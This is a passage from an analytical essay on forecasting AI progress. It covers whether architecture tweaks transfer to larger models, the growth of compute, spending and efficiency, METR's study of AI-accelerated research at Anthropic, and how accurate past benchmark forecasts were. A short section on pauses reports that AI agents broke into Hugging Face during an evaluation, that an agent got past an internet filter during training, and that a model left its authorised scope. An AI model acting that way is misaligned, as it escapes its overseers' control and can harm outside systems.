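In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They judged the changes by the average score on 12 benchmarks. Testing 19 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 62% chance that at least one looks significant. After correcting for this, they found only two clear improvements, each worth less than one percentage point. All three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with one of those two changes failed.

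Small gains over the standard model at 1.2 billion parameters were usually followed by gains at 3 billion. Seven candidates scored above the standard model at both sizes, but their order changed so much that the first ranking did not help in choosing the best.

A technique that fails such a test may still be useful. Zhao and colleagues found that attention residuals, which let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, lowered the score by 6 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 7 points at 3 billion. Two months later Kimi (2026), a brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on attention residuals. The company claims that K3's changes together give it about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but doesn't say how much attention residuals contribute. Attention residuals may help only in very large models, or Zhao and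 colleagues' version may have differed from Kimi's in a way that mattered.

Hyper-connections also did badly in their test, and training broke down at 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek found the original version unstable too, but kept the idea and constrained the matrix that mixes channels between layers. Its entries must be non-negative and every row and column must add up to 1, which stops signals from growing as they pass through the model. DeepSeek-V4 uses this version at 1.6 trillion parameters. So a technique can carry over after someone fixes it, and a forecast based on a test of the original version would be wrong.

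### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Training settings have transferred more reliably than design changes. The best learning rate normally shifts as a model gets wider, so a setting that works in a small trial can ruin a large run. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to rescale a model's starting values and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the learning rate of the inner layers is inversely proportional to width, so a layer four times as wide gets a quarter of the learning rate.

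Yang and colleagues tuned the settings of a model with 40 million parameters and used them for one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times larger. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final training run. This method helps developers choose settings when they enlarge a known design, but they can't use it to tell whether a new design will work.

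A new technique can also carry over to a much larger model. Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and less than a year later Bai and colleagues (*Kimi K2*, 2025) used a version of it to train a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as in the speedrun. They had to add a safeguard because some attention scores grew out of control at that size.

### A few changes account for most of the gains

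If most changes do little, something else has to explain why training has become so much more efficient. By an earlier estimate, models in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than models in 2012 to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations by removing them one at a time from a small transformer.

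Most changes improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from recurrent networks to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

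Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

This follows when two methods have power laws with different exponents. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^(−p) for the old method and C^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p. The factor by which the new method saves compute then grows as

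C^(1 − p/q)

For example, if p is three-quarters of q, 10,000 times more compute makes the new method's advantage ten times larger. When the exponents are equal, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer's later refinements, the advantage stays constant.

Extending their curves to typical 2023 budgets gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better split between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

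The exact share is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it takes about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated by a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the difference in exponents 25% larger or smaller.

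If they are broadly right, a small trial can badly underestimate an important idea, because at that scale a change with a better scaling exponent can look like a minor improvement. The measured pace of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of the same series of mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. Part of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore come from growing compute budgets.

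### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He reasoned that compute keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed. With a fixed amount of compute, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a longer period, methods that can use more compute overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

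AlphaGo and its successors fit Sutton's bitter lesson very well. Language models fit it less clearly, because they use general learning methods but depend on an enormous amount of human writing. Sutton has questioned whether they are an example of his lesson, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still built knowledge into their systems. Convolutional networks, for instance, succeeded at image recognition partly because their designers built them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued the same year that built-in models are still necessary where data are scarce. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute and general methods keep winning but asks how far the range of problems they suit extends.

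A 2020 experiment supports both sides. Google researchers applied a transformer to images with almost none of the built-in assumptions that Brooks described. Convolutional networks, which have more of those assumptions built in, did better when the models were trained on about a million images, but the transformer did better when they were trained on 300 million.

The bitter lesson gives forecasters good reason to bet against methods built on human knowledge, such as hand-written grammar rules or a chess program full of experts' advice. But it would not have helped anyone choose between LSTMs and transformers in 2017, because both are general methods that improve with compute. A forecaster choosing between them needs to know how quickly each improves, which takes experiments over a wide range of scales.

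### Counting the techniques that failed

The table of lags includes only techniques that succeeded, so it can't show how often a promising technique succeeds. A fairer count starts from a list made before the outcome was known, such as the 51 transformer variants in Narang and colleagues' 2021 results. About six of these are in recent leading open models: RMSNorm, SwiGLU and its close relative GeGLU, separate input and output embeddings, and two versions of mixture of experts. A variant picked at random would have had about a 12% chance of being one of them.

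Their experiment would have improved those odds a great deal. The four variants with the lowest final loss were SwiGLU, GeGLU and the two mixtures of experts, and all four lasted. This is weaker evidence than it seems that controlled comparisons predict which techniques will last, because the result and the later adoption aren't independent. Noam Shazeer, one of Narang's co-authors, had helped invent all four, and several members of the team went on to work on PaLM, which used SwiGLU.

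Prominent techniques have also failed to carry over. In 2016 Google rebuilt its translation service around LSTMs, but the transformer appeared the next year and soon replaced them. A forecaster in 2016 could easily have expected LSTMs to dominate for another decade.

Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, had a similar history. One network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real photographs, so each improves by competing with the other. By the end of 2018 this method could produce convincing portraits of people who don't exist. In 2021 OpenAI used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, to beat the best adversarial networks on a standard test of image quality. The best-known image generators of 2022, including DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, all used diffusion. Someone in 2018 could have correctly predicted that generated images would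 keep getting better without foreseeing that diffusion would replace adversarial networks.

Even these two techniques didn't disappear completely. Developers still use adversarial training in parts of some image generators. Recurrence, which would have been counted as a failure in 2020, has returned to language models in a related form because ordinary attention needs more memory as a text gets longer. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a state of constant size, as a recurrent network does, and the other 24 can access the whole text.

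## What drives the trends, and can the drivers continue?

Money, chips and new techniques have all driven AI progress. Each faces a different limit, so a forecaster needs to know roughly how much each has contributed. This is hard to estimate because new techniques reached users in models that also cost far more to train than earlier ones.

### How fast the inputs have grown

The cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016, give or take 0.5, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). This cost covers electricity and the share of the chips' value that a run uses up.

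Training compute grew faster than spending. Epoch AI estimated that compute grew 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Dividing the midpoint, 4.5, by the 2.4-fold annual growth in spending implies that a dollar bought about 1.88 times as much computation each year. Better chips explain only part of this. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that, at a fixed numerical precision, computation per dollar on AI chips grew about 1.4 times a year, doubling every 2.1 years. Much of the rest probably came from lower precision, because a chip can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Developers can't halve the precision many more times, because the newest chips already handle 4-bit numbers.

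For algorithmic efficiency, *Algorithmic progress in language models* used the losses of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues later used benchmark scores instead of loss and estimated a faster but broadly consistent rate of improvement.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It is the amount of compute a developer using the old methods would have needed for the same result.

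| Driver | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest runs | 2.4 times | 14 times |
| Computation per dollar | 1.88 times | 6.6 times |
| Training compute (the two above multiplied) | 4.5 times | 91 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Effective compute (the two above multiplied) | 12.7 times | about 2,060 times |

The last figure is much less certain than it looks. The gain over three years is 380-fold if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency doubles every 14 months, but 18,000-fold if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency doubles every five months.

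The table suggests that effective compute would still grow 5.3-fold a year if spending stayed flat, and 2.8-fold a year if training compute stayed flat. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are about two-thirds and 40% of the current pace.

Both answers are probably too optimistic, because the factors aren't independent. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so fewer new chips would also mean fewer discoveries. Some discoveries also help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In turn, a more efficient method attracts more money by making a large training run a better investment.

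Effective compute treats a tenfold gain in efficiency as equal to a tenfold larger budget for every kind of task, an assumption that had become hard to defend by 2025.

### When scaling seemed to stall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

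OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. By OpenAI's figures, it fixed 38% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, fixed 61%. GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in the mathematics competition on which o1 had done well, compared with 87% for o3-mini. GPT-4.5 also cost developers $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI stopped offering it to them within months.

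The scaling law may still have held, because it predicts a model's loss, not its usefulness. But reinforcement learning had become an alternative that took less compute. It had started from so little that a tenfold increase was still small, and it improved performance in mathematics and programming far more than additional pretraining did.

The same confusion returned in August 2025, when many commentators found GPT-5 disappointing and concluded that AI was reaching its limits. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that nobody should have expected a major leap, because GPT-5 wasn't a significantly bigger model. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute figures, but Epoch AI estimated that the company probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model was a better use of money and time. GPT-5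 still fell on METR's exponential trend for time horizons. A forecaster who predicted its capability by extrapolating the size of OpenAI's flagship models would have gotten both the size and the capability wrong.

Reinforcement learning could sustain the trend, or even steepen it, for a while. Suppose it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, and a company multiplies that compute by ten every four months. After eight months, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. From then on, it can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget. At 4.5 times a year, that is a tenfold increase every 18 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January 2026 update, used this kind of argument to predict that the fast growth since 2024 would slow in 2026 or 2027.

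So far it hasn't, at least on METR's tasks, where the November update still implied roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI also attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which supports the post's account of the cause. But the post's timing is doubtful. The one-time gain may have been larger than the post assumed, or another driver may have taken over before that gain ran out.

Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. A company pays for training once, but a model that reasons ten times longer costs about ten times more on every question. How far this driver can continue therefore depends on how much each answer is worth. A pharmaceutical company might spend $10,000 on one good answer, but almost nobody would spend that on an email. Unless a benchmark curve reports the cost per task, readers can't tell which uses would justify the expense.

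### Power, chips, data and money

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines how large training runs could get by 2030 under four physical limits.

| Limit | Central estimate (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
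| Latency | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time data takes to pass through a model's layers and between chips. It sets a minimum length for each training step, no matter how many chips a company buys.

Epoch AI found that power was the tightest limit on training compute, but that it would still allow a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is about 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release, it would reach that level in late 2029. Epoch AI concluded that the trend in training compute could probably continue to 2030.

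The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would save another factor of two, and that the run would last three times as long. This gives

27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

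which is the output of several large nuclear reactors. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Reaching 6 gigawatts by late 2030 would take growth of about 1.6 times a year, and a company could split the run between several sites. The limit is therefore real but not close, although anyone who wants that much power in 2030 has to start building years before.

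Data is harder to judge. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is about 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that public human writing provides about 300 trillion usable tokens, allowing for some repetition, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At the central estimate, writing alone would support a run of only about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Larger runs require images, video, or model-generated text, and the enormous range in the table reflects how little anyone knew about their value.

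Reinforcement learning has since relieved some of this pressure, because a model working on problems with checkable answers produces its own training material. It helps much less when nobody can check the answer.

Money could run out before any of these. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. They won't spend that much unless AI earns an extraordinary amount.

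Revenue is growing quickly from a much lower base. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Together that is less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. The comparison is rough, since data centres last for years and are also used for other work. But with revenue so far below spending, the growth in spending depends on investors' expectations, which can change in a week. In November, Anthropic was preparing a stock offering that KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as possibly the largest ever.

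If spending slows first, growth should slow gradually, starting in training compute and later in efficiency. The argument that growth will speed up instead depends on AI doing more of the research.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found a 1.9-fold speed-up, is the most detailed outside study of this question. METR staff also wanted to know how much of the speed-up came from AI and whether anything was likely to stop it.

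Mowshowitz quotes the list of what they could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, compute and headcount figures, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The figure of 1.9 measures growth in Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic had earlier given 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference comes from newer models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

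The statistical interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the trend in the index. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

METR then looked for the cause. It was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. This doesn't mean that compute had stopped mattering. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, it keeps contributing the old rate of progress, and the extra speed must come from elsewhere. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra. Treating the contributions as additive,

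1.9 = 1 (the old pace) + 0.72 (from AI) + 0.18 (from other causes)

The 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the same as the whole company's. The two figures needn't conflict, though. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, all the work together gets done 1.85 times as fast.

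The result also went against expectations, which helps METR's credibility. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR explains its doubts in its report, which is translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling up compute, so a marked acceleration would normally need a remarkable increase in some other input.

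The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and noted that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

The main difficulty for outside readers is how much Anthropic redacted from the report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say that they depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

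Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies speed up too. The second reason is fair if the acceleration is dangerous. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and contrasts it with the monthly success rates that OpenAI publishes. KSL reports that METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. That finding makes outside access look more valuable.

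These numbers also matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in two conditions. Overall progress must be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the change must plausibly come from AI and not from other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the definition. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's study, thinks Anthropic already has. Either view is defensible, because the interval for the pace, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the required factor of 2, and the cause of the change is a guess.

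### Rising inputs as a rival explanation

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up. Naam reports their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much of the rest came from AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their view that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

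In a simple model, each step forward takes a fixed percentage more research than the one before, so steady progress requires exponentially growing research. The pace of progress is then proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which research inputs grow each year. If a company's inputs went from growing 1.7-fold a year to growing 3-fold a year, it would eventually progress about twice as fast, even if its AI systems contributed nothing.

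METR's finding on training compute rules out the most obvious version of this explanation, but companies also spend money on data, researchers' time, and chips for experiments. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who made similar points. Some objected that the public evidence was thin, and others argued that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from compute spending that was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Outsiders can't settle the second objection because Anthropic removed the figures needed to check it.

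Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify the same spending. When Anthropic spends more on running its own agents for research, an economist can count the money as a rising input, while METR counts the work as a contribution from AI. Both can be right about the past and still lead to different forecasts. If the speed-up came mainly from money, it should fade when budgets grow more slowly, but if it came from agents that get better without costing more, it could continue.

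Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. A company that copies known methods can improve faster than one that has to invent them. That would make Anthropic's earlier pace a poor baseline, and METR listed an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate might be too high. OpenAI's internal index sped up by only 17%, which fits this explanation better than it fits a large AI-driven speed-up across the whole industry. But catching up doesn't explain Anthropic's progress since it reached the leaders, and by September its models were at or near the top of the public rankings.

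### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If the pace doubles once, it won't necessarily keep doubling. For that to happen, better AI has to speed up research, and the faster research has to improve AI enough to speed up research again.

Several such loops exist at once. In one of them, better AI earns more money to spend on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026) describes each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop's overall effect depends on the product of these elasticities.

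Suppose that making AI 1% better makes research 0.8% faster, and that 1% faster research makes AI 0.5% better. The product is 0.4, so an initial improvement of 1% brings a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

The loop increases the first improvement by two-thirds and then dies out. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

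Wu and colleagues made a rough calculation from existing data and concluded that the loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish "narrow" ability on AI research benchmarks from "broad" ability to do other valuable work. AI might speed up progress in the first without much effect on the second, and METR's result about well-specified tasks can't show which has sped up. In a METR (2026) note, two of the nine coauthors explain that METR's reason for caring about the loops is to forecast whether capabilities will grow faster than their past trend.

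Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the terms of the example, the product would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback would amplify an improvement by only 11% to 25%. He wrote this in September, before METR's report, and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. If AI does account for 0.72 of Anthropic's 1.9, his estimate looks too low for that company, but AI could strongly affect the pace even if the product is not above 1.

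The supply of chips for experiments could weaken the loop. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research as the product of two inputs, thinking and compute, and asks how easily one can replace the other. If they are strong complements, extra thinking soon stops helping. A simple example is

research output = 1 / (0.5/T + 0.5/K)

where T is the amount of thinking and K is the compute for experiments, both starting at 1. With K fixed, ten times the thinking raises output to 1.8, and unlimited thinking only to 2. If the two are good substitutes, there is no such ceiling.

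*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether thinking and compute are substitutes or complements. The basic model found that they are substitutes. A second version, which accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments on the largest models, found that they are complements. Because the result depends on the model, ten years of data from four companies evidently can't settle the question.

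METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too. The next year of scores will be the clearest public test of whether AI's help gave a one-time boost or the loop is close to sustaining itself. The pace should settle near its current level if the boost was one-time and the company's inputs keep growing as before, but it should keep rising if the loop is close to sustaining itself.

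### Pauses and unreleased models

Companies can also choose to pause training. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

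The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused again, halting other training of its most capable models and any testing or use that gave them tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

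Trends in loss or benchmark scores could not have predicted these events, which were caused by break-ins, nervous executives and political pressure. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

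A short pause hardly changes a steep trend. If time horizons double every 110 days, losing two weeks leaves them about 8% lower than they would have been, which is well within the error of METR's measurements. A long pause, or one that many companies join, would have a larger effect, and how likely that is depends on politics.

Withheld releases cause a different problem, because most forecasters see only public models. If companies always release models three months after finishing them, the public trend has the right slope but runs three months late, and the best internal model's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long as the best public model's. If the delay grows, the slope is wrong too. For example, if the delay rises from two months to six over a year, public models advance by only eight months' worth of progress in that year. An outsider would measure two-thirds of the true pace and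 could easily mistake growing caution for a technical slowdown.

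## How accurate have forecasts a few years ahead been?

People have published numerical predictions of AI progress for specific dates for years, and many of those dates have now passed. Most of the predictions were made only a year or so ahead, and a few were made three to five years ahead.

### Mathematics scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

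| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (labelling images that an attacker has altered) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On both MATH and MMLU, the outcome fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected the odds of solving a problem to double by June 2022, but the odds rose about 14-fold. Their forecast for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had found remarkably high, and the best system almost reached it three years early.

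The size of the miss depended on a single release. Google published its mathematics model Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The best score before then was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasting the record on a particular date therefore partly means predicting when companies will publish.

Still, the forecasters hadn't expected anything like Minerva. They may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some of their ranges could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without those limits. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%.

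The past trend wouldn't have helped predict progress on MATH either. The researchers who created the benchmark found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Earlier progress on other new benchmarks was a better guide. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

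Steinhardt then began to publish his own forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other people's. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated the MMLU score, but both were well within his ranges. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far off on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two published models would already give 74.2%.

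Two questions are too few to show that anyone is a skilled forecaster, so Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed the improvements he expected on MATH and how much each might add. Most of them happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text. He thinks the largest gain, about 8 points, came from training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. The researchers had done this only to get solutions in a convenient format. A similar technique later became central to reasoning models.

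### A gold medal by 2025

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

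| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so the gold medal alone wouldn't show that the experts were wrong. Progress was faster than they expected on all four questions, which is stronger evidence. But the four errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models in general would improve was likely to forecast too little progress on every question.

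The superforecasters did worse partly because they started from old information. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already reached 50%, and Steinhardt attributes their low estimate to missing this result. The experts may have heard about Minerva sooner.

The participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Their errors on AI therefore didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

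Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. These results are a reason not to trust one person's judgement, but they are weak evidence about AI in particular. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

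### What people expected of 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for AI in 2025 from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The respondents were unusually confident of fast progress, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results in an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

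| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
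| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. They gave 684 ranges over the five benchmarks, and 81% contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. But all 684 ranges concern the same five outcomes, so the same people could easily have looked badly calibrated if AI had progressed faster or slower that year. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and its 81% figure may still be based on the lower number.

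The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. The later group also started from a high figure. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, and Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the outcome, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

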